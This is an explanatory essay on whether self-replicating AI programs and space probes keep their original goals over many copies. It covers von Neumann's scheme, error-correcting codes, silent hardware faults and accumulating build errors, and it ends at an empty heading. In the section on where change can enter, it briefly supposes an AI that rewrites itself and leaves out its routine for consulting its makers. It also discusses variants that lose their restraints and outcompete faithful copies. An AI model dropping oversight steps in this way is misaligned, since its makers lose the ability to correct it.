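# Goal drift and error correction in self-replicating AI copies and probes

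## What is copied when a machine copies itself

Research on goal drift in self-replicating machines is about whether the billionth copy of a machine will still have the goal that engineers gave the first. A self-replicating machine makes copies of itself, which can then do the same. It may be an AI program, which a computer can duplicate like any other file, or a spacecraft that mines an asteroid in a distant star system, builds more spacecraft from the metal and sends them to other stars. Nobody has built such a spacecraft. Either kind of machine could exist in billions, run for a very long time and act far from anyone able to correct it. Even a rare change in what a copy pursues could then have large effects.

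Goal drift is a change in what a system pursues that its original goals would not justify, whatever the cause. It is easily confused with copying error, which is a difference between a copy's stored data and the original's. A copying error may not affect the goals, since most of a spacecraft's data concerns things like pumps and welds, and goals may also change without any copying error. Telling these cases apart requires an account of how a machine can copy itself, and the standard account dates from the late 1940s.

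### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann, lecturing in Illinois in December 1949, began from the puzzle that living things reproduce without getting simpler, while machines seem unable to. A machine that makes another machine must hold a full description of the product as well as the means to assemble it. This suggests that every machine is more complicated than whatever it makes, so each generation of machines must be simpler than the last.

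To resolve this, he imagined about a dozen kinds of elementary part (rigid bars, switches, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld and cut) floating in unlimited supply around the machine. The scheme uses a description, a chain of parts that encodes in binary the steps for building some machine. A constructor reads the chain and carries out the steps, using up the chain as it goes. A copier turns any chain into two identical ones without interpreting it. A controller switches the constructor and the copier on in the right order.

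The chain can describe the constructor, copier and controller themselves. In that case, the controller first starts the copier, which produces two descriptions. It then starts the constructor, which consumes one of them and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the remaining description to the new machine and releases it. The offspring has everything its parent started with. The parent has no description left and cannot reproduce again, but if the copier makes three descriptions instead of two, the parent keeps one and can repeat the cycle.

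In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the subject, Taylor and Dorin (2020) attribute the success of von Neumann's design to its two uses of the description. The constructor interprets the description, and the copier copies it without interpreting it. If the description had to contain a description of itself, that second description would have to contain a third, without end. Copying the description uninterpreted avoids this regress. Von Neumann explained in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948) that the scheme is not circular, because the machine is complete before its description is added, and adding the description does not change the machine.

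Building from a description also keeps the parent's wear and tear from being copied into its offspring. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes a different kind of machine, worked out by Richard Laing in 1977, that inspects its own body and builds what it finds. A bent gear in the parent could therefore reappear in the offspring. In von Neumann's scheme, the bent gear affects the offspring only if it impairs the parent's ability to build or copy.

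Von Neumann then added one more component, D, which can be any machine. If the description also covers D, each offspring comes with its own D. A random change to a single element of the constructor, copier or controller usually stops reproduction. A change in the part of the description that specifies those three produces a sterile offspring. But if the change is in the part that specifies D, the offspring has a different D and can still reproduce, passing the new D on.

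A machine's goal belongs with D. The cycle of copying and building works the same way whether the finished machine maps planets or dismantles them. Damage to the copying machinery therefore tends to disappear from the population, because the damaged machines leave no descendants. An altered goal, however, can be passed down through the generations without impairing reproduction. A variant is a copy whose goals or design differ from the original in a way that its own copies inherit. A faithful copy is one that still pursues the original goals.

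The division would be less clean in an AI. A neural network holds its skills and its goals in the same mass of numbers, with no separate component D, so a random change could easily harm both. Von Neumann thought that most random changes would be lethal, but he was glad that some would not be. He proposed including inheritable change in the definition of self-reproduction, partly to rule out growing crystals, and he hoped for machines that would become more capable over the generations. Taylor and Dorin note that engineers who want to use self-replicating machines usually regard that possibility as a danger.

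### Programs and probes

A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. Von Neumann did not propose it. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of the field, several writers suggested the idea in 1978 and 1979, and Freitas followed with the first quantitative engineering analysis. The physicist Frank Tipler, who often gets the credit, made it famous. As the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams recounts, Tipler argued that a civilisation would only have to pay for the first few probes, and that their descendants could fill the galaxy in 300 million years. Since none are here, he concluded that no such civilisation exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no intelligent species would be irresponsible enough to release such machines.

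The appeal of self-replicating probes is economic. In *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980), Valdes and Freitas found that reproducing probes outperform nonreproducing ones when a search covers more than 1,000 stars at distances beyond 100 light-years.

A software copy runs on a computer that people have already built and tested, so in von Neumann's terms it needs only the copier. A probe also needs the constructor, because it has to build the hardware for its copy, and this is far more work. In the design that Freitas sketched, each memory store holds about 9 trillion bits, a little over a terabyte, and takes some 250 hours to copy. Building the rest of the probe takes a thousand years. A 443-tonne package lands on a moon of a Jupiter-like planet and takes 500 years to grow into a factory, which then takes another 500 years to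 build a single new probe weighing about ten million tonnes with its fuel.

In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), the aerospace engineer Alex Ellery describes a quicker process, in which machines 3D-print their successors from asteroids and moons within a few years of arrival. His group had printed electric motors by then but, as he acknowledged in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), had not yet printed the active computing devices on which a probe's goals would run.

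### Where change can enter

The most familiar place for an error is stored data. A cosmic ray could flip one bit in a probe's memory during the flight, so that a rule protecting inhabited planets no longer protects any of them. Unless something repairs the bit, every later probe that takes its description from that memory inherits the altered rule.

A machine can also be built wrong from a perfect description. Suppose an asteroid refinery produces slightly impure silicon, and the new probe's processor occasionally gets a comparison backwards as a result. Checking the probe's memory against its parent's would show no difference, but the probe would not always follow the rule stored there. Freitas included inspection robots called Verifiers to sample ore, chemicals and finished parts for faults like this. The next generation need not inherit the flaw, because it is built from the intact description,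 but it may if the faulty processor also runs the factory.

A probe's running mind can also change as it learns, even if its original description sits untouched in storage. After managing a mine for five centuries, a probe might come to pursue ore for its own sake. Copies made from the original file would start without this goal, but copies made from a snapshot of the running system would inherit it, and more surely the more accurate the snapshot. Ellery would prevent this by putting the control system in a read-only format, so that the probe cannot learn. But he also writes that adapting to unfamiliar star systems requires learning or evolution, so his remedy would remove something he thinks a probe needs.

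Finally, someone may redesign the successor on purpose. Ellery expects makers to broadcast improved designs to their probes. Freitas imagined two probes meeting at a moon, then comparing and editing their memories before building offspring. An AI that writes a faster version of itself might leave out a slow routine for consulting its makers because it judged the routine redundant. No part would have malfunctioned, and any system for preventing copying errors would then preserve the new design just as it had preserved the old one.

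### Lineage depth and the number of copies

How reliable copying has to be depends on whether one counts the total number of copies or the lineage depth, which is the number of successive copyings between the original and a given copy. Lineage depth can stay small while the number of copies becomes huge.

Suppose each machine builds two more in every cycle and keeps reproducing alongside its offspring. The population triples each cycle, reaching 3^24, or about 282 billion, after 24 cycles. (Ellery gives 424 billion for the same case because his formula adds the populations of all 24 generations and so counts surviving machines repeatedly.) The number of machines k copyings away from the original is C(24, k) × 2^k, where C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k cycles out of 24. Forty-eight machines are therefore direct offspring of the original, the most distant are 24 copyings away, and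 the average is 16.

Estimating the number of generations from distance gives a very different answer. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, and Ellery's figure for the density of nearby stars puts neighbours a few light-years apart. If a line of probes crosses the galaxy in hops of 5 light-years and makes a new copy at each stop, the design is copied 20,000 times in succession. Ellery says that probes could colonise the whole galaxy within 24 generations. That is enough generations to produce the number of probes needed, but crossing the galaxy in 24 generations would require hops averaging more than 4,000 light-years. He assumes a first hop of 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, which is only 10 light-years. The error matters because he relies on the small number of generations when he dismisses the idea that probes might evolve into predators and prey. Freitas's figures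 are more consistent with these distances, since ten million years to explore the galaxy at a thousand years per generation makes 10,000 generations.

The risk depends on both a copy's depth, which is the number of copyings between it and the original, and the total number of copyings. If each copying has a chance p of introducing a change that nothing catches, a copy at depth d has a (1 − p)^d chance of having an unaltered line of descent, and N copyings produce about N × p uncaught changes in all.

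| Chance of an uncaught change per copying | Chance of a change somewhere in a line of 20,000 copyings | Changes expected in 282 billion copyings |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | About 2% | About 282,000 |
| One in a trillion | About 2 in 100 million | About 0.3 |

At an error rate of one in a million, a probe on the far side of the galaxy is very probably a faithful copy, but the population still contains hundreds of thousands of altered machines. Freitas used the same rate, borrowed from biological genes, to argue that significant evolution would take at least a million generations, or a billion years. That may be right for a long series of improvements in one line of descent, but it does not account for the many parallel lines in which a single change could occur.

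Depth grows only when copies make further copies, so a company can keep every copy of an AI at depth one, however many it runs, by starting each from the same master file. Probes mostly lack this option.

### The dispute

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that error correction could preserve an AI's stored values for a very long time. Ellery thinks that probes can effectively halt their evolution by keeping spare copies of the program and using error-correcting codes, which add extra symbols to data so that a machine can find and undo a limited number of errors. The opposing argument is that selection can still occur when nearly all copies are faithful. If one variant leaves more copies than the others and its copies inherit that advantage, its share of the population grows. The worrying case is a variant that has lost a goal or restraint that uses resources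 it could otherwise put into making copies. Shulman doubts that values use enough resources for this to matter in a race to expand. Freitas recognised in 1980 that imperfect copying would allow selection, though he expected it to favour the probes that copied themselves most accurately.

Lineage depth also matters. In a population where all machines compete with one another, a single variant that multiplies 1 percent faster per generation than 282 billion faithful copies needs about 2,650 generations to match their number. It would have ample time to do so in 20,000 generations, but no chance in 24. Even if stored data were perfectly protected, such a variant could still arise through faulty hardware, learning or redesign. It would then have to keep its advantage for all that time among faithful copies that vastly outnumbered it and might act against it.

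## Keeping stored goals intact with error-correcting codes

Corruption of stored data is the source of goal drift that engineers know best how to prevent. Radiation, worn memory cells and failing disks constantly flip bits, and engineers have used error-correcting codes to repair the damage since the 1940s. The designer of a self-replicating machine would need to know how much extra storage these codes require to keep a goal intact over billions of copies and years, and which kinds of damage they would fail to correct.

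### How a code repairs data

The simplest method is to store each bit three times and use the majority value. This corrects the error if one copy flips, but gives the wrong value if two do, and the data takes up three times the space.

A parity bit takes far less storage but gives less protection. It is one extra bit, set so that the number of 1s in a group is even. If any one bit flips, the number becomes odd, which shows that the group contains an error but not where. If two bits flip, the number is even again and the error goes undetected.

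In 1950 Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a way to locate an error with overlapping parity checks. His (7,4) code turns four data bits into seven, with the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and parity bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The parity bit at position 1 makes the number of 1s even across positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The one at position 2 does the same for 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the one at position 4 for 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each position belongs to a different combination of groups, so the pattern of failed checks identifies the flipped bit. For example, the data 1011 becomes 0110011. If position 6 flips, the checks at positions 2 and 4 fail, and adding 2 and 4 gives the position of the error. The code corrects one error, as storing three copies does, but takes 1.75 times the space of the original data instead of three times.

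If a word contains two errors, the machine corrects it wrongly. For example, if positions 6 and 7 both flip, only the check at position 1 fails, so the machine flips position 1, which was correct. The result is a valid codeword for different data, 1000. All three checks now pass, and later corrections will preserve the wrong value. Engineers often add an eighth bit, a parity bit for the whole word, so that the machine can detect a double error and stop instead of changing another bit.

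The number of errors a code can correct depends on the Hamming distance between its codewords, which is the number of positions in which two codewords differ. To correct e errors, a code needs a distance of at least 2e + 1 between any two codewords, so that a word with e errors is still closer to its original than to any other codeword. At a distance of 2e, e errors could leave the word halfway between two codewords. Three copies and the (7,4) code both have distance 3 and correct one error, while five copies have distance 5 and correct two.

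Damage often comes in bursts, as when a scratch crosses a disk. Reed–Solomon codes, introduced in 1960, handle bursts by working on symbols of several bits, usually bytes. The encoder uses the data symbols to define a polynomial and stores its value at more points than are needed to determine it. With two data symbols, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the machine stores four points on the line and one becomes wrong. The other three still lie on the original line. Any other line meets the original at most once, so it can pass through at most two of the four stored points. In general, 2e extra symbols are enough to correct e wrong ones.

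A Reed-Solomon code common in spacecraft adds 32 check bytes to every 223 bytes of data and can correct up to 16 wrong bytes in the resulting block. A byte with eight wrong bits is no harder to correct than a byte with one. A burst of errors across 121 neighbouring bits affects at most 16 bytes, so the code can correct it.

Claude Shannon's 1948 noisy-channel theorem gives the limit on what any code can achieve. Every noisy memory has a capacity, the largest share of its bits that can reliably carry data. Below that capacity, codes can make the chance of error as small as desired if the data blocks are long enough. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the capacity is 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For p = 10^-10, H(p) is about 3.5 × 10^-9, so in principle four extra bits per billion would be enough.

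The theorem does not guarantee an error chance of zero, so any particular code will fail if it runs for long enough. It also does not show how to build good codes, although modern ones come close to the limit. It assumes that the decoder makes no mistakes and that the noise is no worse than expected. Most importantly, data left uncorrected for too long cannot be recovered. If a bit has a 10^-10 chance of flipping each day, it will flip about 36 times in a billion years and end up as likely to be wrong as right. At p = 1/2 the capacity is zero, so no code can recover the data.

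### A billion years of scrubbing

Scrubbing keeps errors from accumulating. The machine regularly rereads its memory, corrects the errors it finds and writes the result back. Data is lost only if more bits flip between scrubbings than the code can correct.

The following illustration uses assumed rates. Suppose that 10^11 probes each store a file of 10^12 bits (125 gigabytes) and scrub it every day for a billion years, and that every stored bit has a 10^-10 chance of flipping each day, independently of the rest. If a probe keeps n copies of each bit, with n odd, the vote fails when k = (n + 1)/2 copies flip on the same day. The expected number of uncorrected errors in the whole fleet is

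E ≈ B × M × D × C(n, k) × p^k

where B is the number of bits, M the number of probes, D the number of days (3.65 × 10^11), p the daily chance of a flip and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k copies out of n.

| Copies of each bit | Flips in one day that defeat the vote | Expected uncorrected errors in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10^15 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 × 10^5 |
| 7 | 4 | 10^-4 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 × 10^-14 |

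With seven copies of each bit, the chance that any bit in any probe goes permanently wrong is about one in 10,000. Each additional pair of copies reduces the expected number of errors by a factor of about three billion. Since each pair takes the same amount of storage, the error rate falls exponentially as storage grows. A fleet a billion times larger would need only two more copies of each bit to be as reliable.

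The result depends heavily on how often the probes scrub. If they scrubbed once a year instead of once a day, seven copies would let through about 6,000 errors, because flips would have a whole year to accumulate in four copies of the same bit.

Repetition also uses more storage than this reliability requires. The Reed–Solomon code with 32 check bytes needs 14 percent more storage than the bare data, and it fails only if 17 or more bytes in one 255-byte block are corrupted between scrubbings. On the same assumptions, the expected number of failures is about 10^-97.

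In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that digital error correction can virtually eliminate small hardware errors in storage, communication and computation, because the chance that random damage changes most of the copies falls exponentially with the number of copies. They do not claim that error correction would stop goals from shifting as a machine learns.

They also cite a calculation of the storage needed to keep a petabyte intact for a billion years. It assumes the failure rate of ordinary working memory, about 1.5 × 10^-11 per bit per day, which is probably worse than that of long-term storage. A single unprotected bit would have a 0.4 percent chance of never flipping over that time. With three copies and a daily vote, about a million errors would remain in the petabyte. With five copies, the petabyte would have a 99.99 percent chance of surviving intact.

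The calculation then allows for accidents such as earthquakes by keeping the data at five sites. Each site has a 0.1 percent chance of losing its data on any day, and operators restore lost data within a day. This gives a 99.96 percent chance that the sites never all fail together, and requires 25 times the original storage in total. That much storage would be hard to provide for all of a civilisation's data but easy for a few crucial files. The estimate assumes a civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces worn-out hardware. A probe between stars would have to carry its own spares, and all its storage sites would be in the same spacecraft.

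### A coding plan for lunar replicators

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), Ellery and Eiben apply these methods to self-replicating factories on the Moon. They want the factories to multiply without evolving. Their first safeguard is to keep perhaps five copies of each stored "gene" and protect them with several codes, one inside another.

They base the nesting on a standard for spacecraft radio links. The sender first applies a Reed–Solomon code and then a convolutional code, which adds check bits continuously along the stream instead of block by block. The receiver decodes the convolutional code first. When that decoder fails, it tends to produce a burst of wrong bits, which the Reed–Solomon code is good at repairing. Designers can add more layers to reach any error rate they like, but this takes more memory.

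Ellery and Eiben also suggest a protected counter that stops a line of machines from copying itself after a set number of generations, much as many animal cells can divide only a limited number of times. The counter would need especially strong protection, because if a machine passed a broken counter on to its copies, their line would have no generation limit.

They propose a target of 10^-15 errors per bit, well below the 10^-9 that they say space systems routinely achieve. They multiply this target by a maximum population of a million machines and call the result, 10^-9, the error rate per machine. It is the expected number of machines, out of the million, in which one particular bit is wrong, and it ignores how many bits each machine holds. If each machine has 10^12 bits of memory, about one copying in a thousand would introduce an error, so a million copyings would introduce about a thousand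 errors. After the 20,000 successive copyings that it might take to cross the galaxy, a probe would carry about 20 errors.

The target makes more sense for the small machines that Ellery and Eiben have in mind. They plan to use magnetic core memory, which needs a ferrite ring for every bit, so 10^12 bits would take a trillion rings. With a million bits per machine, the expected number of errors in the whole population falls to 0.001. Their method should also do much better than their target. If each of five copies has an independent error rate of 10^-9, a majority vote lowers the rate to about 10^-26. The expected number of errors across a million machines with 10^12 bits each would then be about 10^-8.

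Codes protect only discrete symbols, which is a harder problem for the plan. If a stored 1 drifts slightly towards 0, the machine still reads it as a 1 and can rewrite it exactly. It can't restore an analogue value this way, because there is no discrete level to return it to. Ellery and Eiben's factories would store their program digitally but print their controllers as analogue neural networks, since digital processors made from vacuum tubes would be enormous. Ellery and Eiben want the connection strengths in these networks to stay fixed so that the machines cannot learn. But they admit that each printed circuit would need some adjustment to compensate for manufacturing variations, and no code on the stored program can check that adjustment.

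*AGI and Lock-in* treats discreteness as a safe assumption, because almost all AI systems run on discrete numbers and a digital computer can simulate an analogue one to any precision. The assumption is reasonable for machines that run on chips from Earth, but less so for a replicator that can use only the electronics it can print.

### When errors arrive together

An expected error count of 10^-97 is not reassuring, because the calculation leaves out events that are far more likely. The formula multiplies the chances of separate flips, which is valid only if the flips are independent. They are not independent in a common-mode failure, where a single cause damages all the redundant copies or checkers in the same way. Adding more copies of the same kind does not prevent such a failure.

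Measurements of ordinary storage show that errors cluster. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises a six-month test at the physics laboratory CERN in 2007, which wrote about 97 petabytes across 3,000 computers and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted. The test detected 500 errors, all on 100 of the computers, whereas errors spread at random would have affected about 460. The paper also cites a 2008 study by the storage company NetApp of 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months. Of more than 400,000 checksum mismatches, 30,000 went undetected by the controllers that manage the disks and were found only during scrubbing.

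Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, suffered a more concentrated fault. In November 2023 it stopped sending readable data. Engineers traced the problem to a failed memory chip, which had corrupted about 3 percent of the memory in the computer that packages data for transmission, according to NASA (2024). They could not tell whether a particle from space had hit the chip or it had worn out after 46 years. Since they could not repair it, they divided the affected code into sections, moved these elsewhere in the memory and updated every reference to the old locations. A signal took 22.5 hours to travel each way, and the engineers could not read the spacecraft's status again for five months.

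A code spread across many chips could have reconstructed the missing 3 percent on board. Correcting a wrong byte takes two check bytes if its position is unknown, but restoring a missing byte at a known position takes only one, so the Reed–Solomon code described above can restore 32 missing bytes out of 255. The spacecraft would still have needed working memory to hold the restored bytes and a way to rearrange its software around the gap. People on Earth did the rearranging for Voyager, but a probe ten light-years away would get no answer from Earth for 20 years.

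Some events affect every copy of the goal in a probe, however widely the designers spread the copies inside it. A fleet of 10^11 probes lasting a billion years accumulates 10^20 probe-years. If such an event strikes a given probe once in a trillion years on average, it will happen about 100 million times across the fleet, whether each probe keeps nine copies of its goal or 900.

Most of these events would not cause goal drift. A meteoroid that destroys the memory disables the probe, and a probe whose goal file has turned to noise is unlikely to build anything. The dangerous events change every stored copy of the goals to the same readable alternative. Random damage almost never does this, but a bug in the scrubbing software could, and every probe in the fleet might have the same bug. NASA guarded against shared bugs on the Space Shuttle, whose five computers Ellery and Eiben take as their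 model for redundancy. During critical phases of flight, four of the computers ran the same program, while the fifth held a backup program written by a different team.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise that errors are not always independent. They note that no arrangement of a computer's data will protect it from a meteor strike, so they propose storing copies in many distant places. They add that events which cause many errors at once are usually easy to notice, because someone sees the accident or the system promptly malfunctions. This works well against meteors and earthquakes, but less well against a faulty scrubbing program or processor, which could alter every copy without any visible accident.

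### Computing with unreliable parts

Scrubbing is itself a computation. A processor that gets the vote wrong could overwrite nine good copies with bad ones, so storage cannot be more reliable than the circuits that maintain it.

Von Neumann took up this problem in 1952. He supposed that every logic gate in a circuit gives the wrong output with some small probability ε. In his scheme, as *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) explains, many copies of the computation run in parallel, and majority gates regularly bring the copies back into agreement. The majority gates are noisy too. If each takes three of the copies' outputs and passes on the most common value, and a fraction x of the outputs are wrong beforehand, the fraction wrong afterwards is

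x′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

The term 3x² − 2x³ is the chance that at least two of the three inputs are wrong, and the rest of the formula accounts for the gate's own mistakes. Suppose gates fail 1 percent of the time and 10 percent of the outputs are wrong. One round of voting reduces the share of wrong outputs to 3.7 percent, a second to 1.4 percent and a third to 1.1 percent, which is close to the lowest these gates can reach. Most of the copies are still right, so the computation can continue.

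If ε is 1/6 or more, voting no longer helps, and the copies drift towards being half right and half wrong. *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009) gives the same threshold for von Neumann's model, and cites an estimate that parts that fail 1 percent of the time would need thousandfold redundancy. Nicholas Pippenger extended von Neumann's analysis to gates with k inputs and showed that ε must be below (k − 1)/2k in circuits where each gate feeds only one other.

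Below the threshold, long computations need relatively little redundancy. In a computation with w operations, each operation needs a chance of failure well below 1/w. Because the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of copies, that number only has to grow in proportion to log w, and the whole computation takes about w log w operations. Going from 10^20 to 10^40 operations only doubles the number of copies needed. Von Neumann argued for this scaling, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made the argument rigorous, according to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023). *AGI and Lock-in* relies on this scaling to extend error correction from an AI's stored values to its thinking.

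### Processors that miscalculate without warning

Von Neumann's gates fail at random and independently of one another, but operators of large data centres have found processors that fail differently. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without any sign of an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a report on Facebook's computers, gives the example of a processor that multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 5, with nothing in the error logs. Engineers had mostly blamed such errors on radiation, which strikes at random, but Facebook found that some are specific to a particular chip and can be reproduced.

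Google has since measured how common these chips are. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) draws on 11 computing platforms and estimates that about one chip in 1,000 has a manufacturing defect that causes silent corruption, with no real improvement over four generations of hardware. The median defective processor gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every seven weeks, which is far above the rate of errors from radiation.

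*AGI and Lock-in* describes normal hardware as so reliable that engineers rarely bother with error-corrected computation. Most chips are that reliable, but a large population will contain many that are not. If probes had processors as good as Google's, about 100 million probes in a fleet of 10^11 would run on an unreliable chip.

Codes that protect memory do not catch a processor's miscalculations, because the memory stores whatever wrong answer the processor gives it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from the clusters where ByteDance trains AI models. The number of errors that the memory's codes recorded did not correlate with the miscalculations. Only a quarter of the cases turned up in testing before deployment, while 40 percent appeared after about a year of use, apparently because the circuits had aged. Standard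 stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective devices, because many miscalculated only on particular operations and ranges of numbers.

Repeating a calculation on the same chip catches some of these faults. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU and saw only three distinct wrong results, so a second run would almost always have exposed an error. But when Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had caused problems, error rates ranged from one in 100 million to 100 percent. If a machine takes all its votes on one processor, a chip that errs every time could make a wrong answer win, which is a common-mode failure.

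A single fault may also damage several bits together. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. More than 60 percent of the resulting bit-flip events involved multiple bits, and the corrupted addresses tended to recur at regular intervals. A code designed for isolated, scattered flips is poorly suited to such errors.

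Training a large AI model uses so many processors that rare faults become routine. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 5.5 percent of the interruptions (37) in a job on about 32,000 GPUs to silent corruption or other numerical problems. Radiation contributes little to these faults on the ground, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) suggests that it may matter more if companies go ahead with proposed data centres in space.

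These faults matter for goals because any goals a neural network has are stored in its weights, which are set by training. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed tests for silent corruption. When they trained from scratch, the loss, a standard measure of a model's error, was almost the same on both, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One machine had no corruption for 450 steps, and then its weights began to diverge about as fast as those on machines with far more errors. Apparently, a small error was enough to push training onto a different path.

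Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had come in a different order. One faulty machine's model scored zero on one set of questions after a late burst of errors. These results are mildly reassuring because the corruption either had no more effect than reordering the data or was easy to notice. However, accuracy on such questions reveals little about what goals a model would pursue.

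The faults that do the most lasting damage can be the hardest to see. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into small language models during training. Errors in the calculations that determine which words a model attends to barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. Errors elsewhere in the forward pass, when the model computes its outputs, often caused a bigger jump that later training smoothed out. Once training is over, error-correcting codes will preserve the final weights exactly, including any effect the faults had on them.

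Operators can check calculations during training with little overhead. Xia and colleagues repeat the most vulnerable calculations and monitor others, which adds 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time. Lei and colleagues' system detects suspicious results during training and confirms them when processors would otherwise be idle, with an overhead of 0.86 percent. ByteDance identifies a faulty GPU by comparing its output with that of healthy GPUs running the same work, then removes it from the cluster.

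A probe could do the same only if it carried several processors, preferably of different designs so that they did not share a defect. It would also need spares to replace the processors it retired. Once the spares ran out, it would have to manufacture new processors in a factory run by the old ones.

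## Errors in building the next machine

A probe with a flawless description of itself can still build a bad copy, because its tools have limited accuracy. Those tools also make the next generation's tools, so errors can accumulate. If a probe's milling machine cuts slightly inaccurately, the milling machine it builds for its copy will be slightly misshapen and may cut even less accurately. After enough generations, the probes could stop working even though the stored description hasn't changed, so error-correcting codes would not detect the problem.

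### Ribosomes that build ribosomes

The chemist Leslie Orgel described this problem in living cells in 1963. Cells build their proteins with ribosomes, large molecular machines that read a copy of a gene and link amino acids in the order it specifies. Ribosomes consist partly of protein, so cells need existing ribosomes to make new ones. A ribosome that makes mistakes can therefore help produce new ribosomes that make even more mistakes.

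Cells build proteins much less accurately than they copy DNA. According to *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis*, ribosomes misread about one unit in 10,000, while the machinery that copies DNA gets about one in 100 million wrong. A protein of 400 amino acids therefore has about a 4 percent chance of containing a mistake even if its gene is perfect.

Orgel's reasoning comes down to a short formula:

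e′ = E + αe

Here e is the error rate of one generation of ribosomes and e′ is that of the next. E is the rate at which even perfect ribosomes would err, and α measures how strongly existing errors produce new ones. If α is below 1, the error rate settles at E/(1 − α). With E at 1 in 10,000, that is 2 in 10,000 when α is 0.5 and 10 in 10,000 when α is 0.9. If α is 1 or more, the error rate keeps rising. With the same E and α at 1.1, more than a tenth of the units are wrong after 50 generations. This runaway loss of quality is called an error catastrophe, a term biologists also use for a limit that Manfred Eigen found for copied genetic information.

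Orgel proposed the process as a cause of ageing, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* cites studies from the 1980s that found no rise in errors in human cells after many divisions, or in ribosomes from the livers of ageing mice, though it finds weaknesses in those studies. A more recent review, *Error-prone translation as a driver of proteostasis collapse and neurodegeneration*, argues that errors become more frequent with age. Either way, cells have kept dividing for billions of years, so the machinery that builds their proteins must be accurate enough to avoid collapse.

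In Orgel's formula, α alone decides the outcome. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1984), in *Origins of Life*, modelled a case where the machines' present condition matters too. He imagined a droplet of molecules that help to build one another. If a fraction x of their parts are right, the chance that a newly placed part is right is

φ(x) = 1/(1 + ab^(−x))

where a is the number of wrong choices for each right one and b is how strongly perfect molecules favour the right choice. With a = 8 and b = 64, for example, a droplet with more than half its parts right improves until two-thirds are right. One with fewer than half right declines until only a third are. If a probe's workshop behaved like this, it could recover from small faults for thousands of generations, and then a single batch of contaminated metal could push it past the midpoint. Its descendants would go on declining after the bad metal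 had run out.

### Kowald's declining probes

Axel Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, applied Orgel's idea to spacecraft. Kowald, who studies ageing, wanted to explain why no alien probes have turned up in the solar system, even on Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, which a NASA spacecraft had recently reached. His model has two equations:

S(n) = q^n

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d)

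S(n) is the performance of a generation-n probe as a fraction of the original's, and q is the fraction of performance kept at each copying. T(n) is the time a generation-n probe takes to build a copy. It increases as performance falls and becomes infinite when performance reaches S_d, the level at which building stops.

Kowald set q at 0.95, so each round of copying loses 5 percent of function, and S_d at 0.1. He set k at 425, which makes the first copy take 500 years. He placed the stars 5 light-years apart and had the probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light, so each hop takes another 500 years.

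The probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000. By the 44th generation, building one copy takes about 91,000 years. The 45th generation falls below 10 percent of the original function and cannot reproduce, so the expansion never passes 225 light-years. Probes that lost nothing in copying would have covered that distance in 45,000 years.

The equations assume the decline that they illustrate. Since q is below 1, function shrinks towards zero however small the loss, and the only question is how many generations it takes. Rewriting the model in Orgel's form shows how much depends on this. If L is the fraction of function a probe has lost, Kowald's figures give

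L′ = 0.05 + 0.95L

Each copy inherits 95 percent of its parent's loss of function and adds another 5 percentage points, so the loss levels off only when nothing works. If repairs and better tools cut the inherited share to 90 percent, function would level off at half the original, and the probes could go on building a copy about every 1,060 years. If the share were 50 percent, function would stay near 90 percent and each copy would take about 530 years. The probes can keep building at any share below about 94.4 percent, so the 95 percent in Kowald's example is only slightly too high.

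Kowald calls his model a toy model and grants that a probe could in principle copy itself accurately enough to stay above the threshold, as cells do. His explanation for the missing probes depends on a separate argument that nobody would want to build one that accurate.

### Would anyone pay for accuracy?

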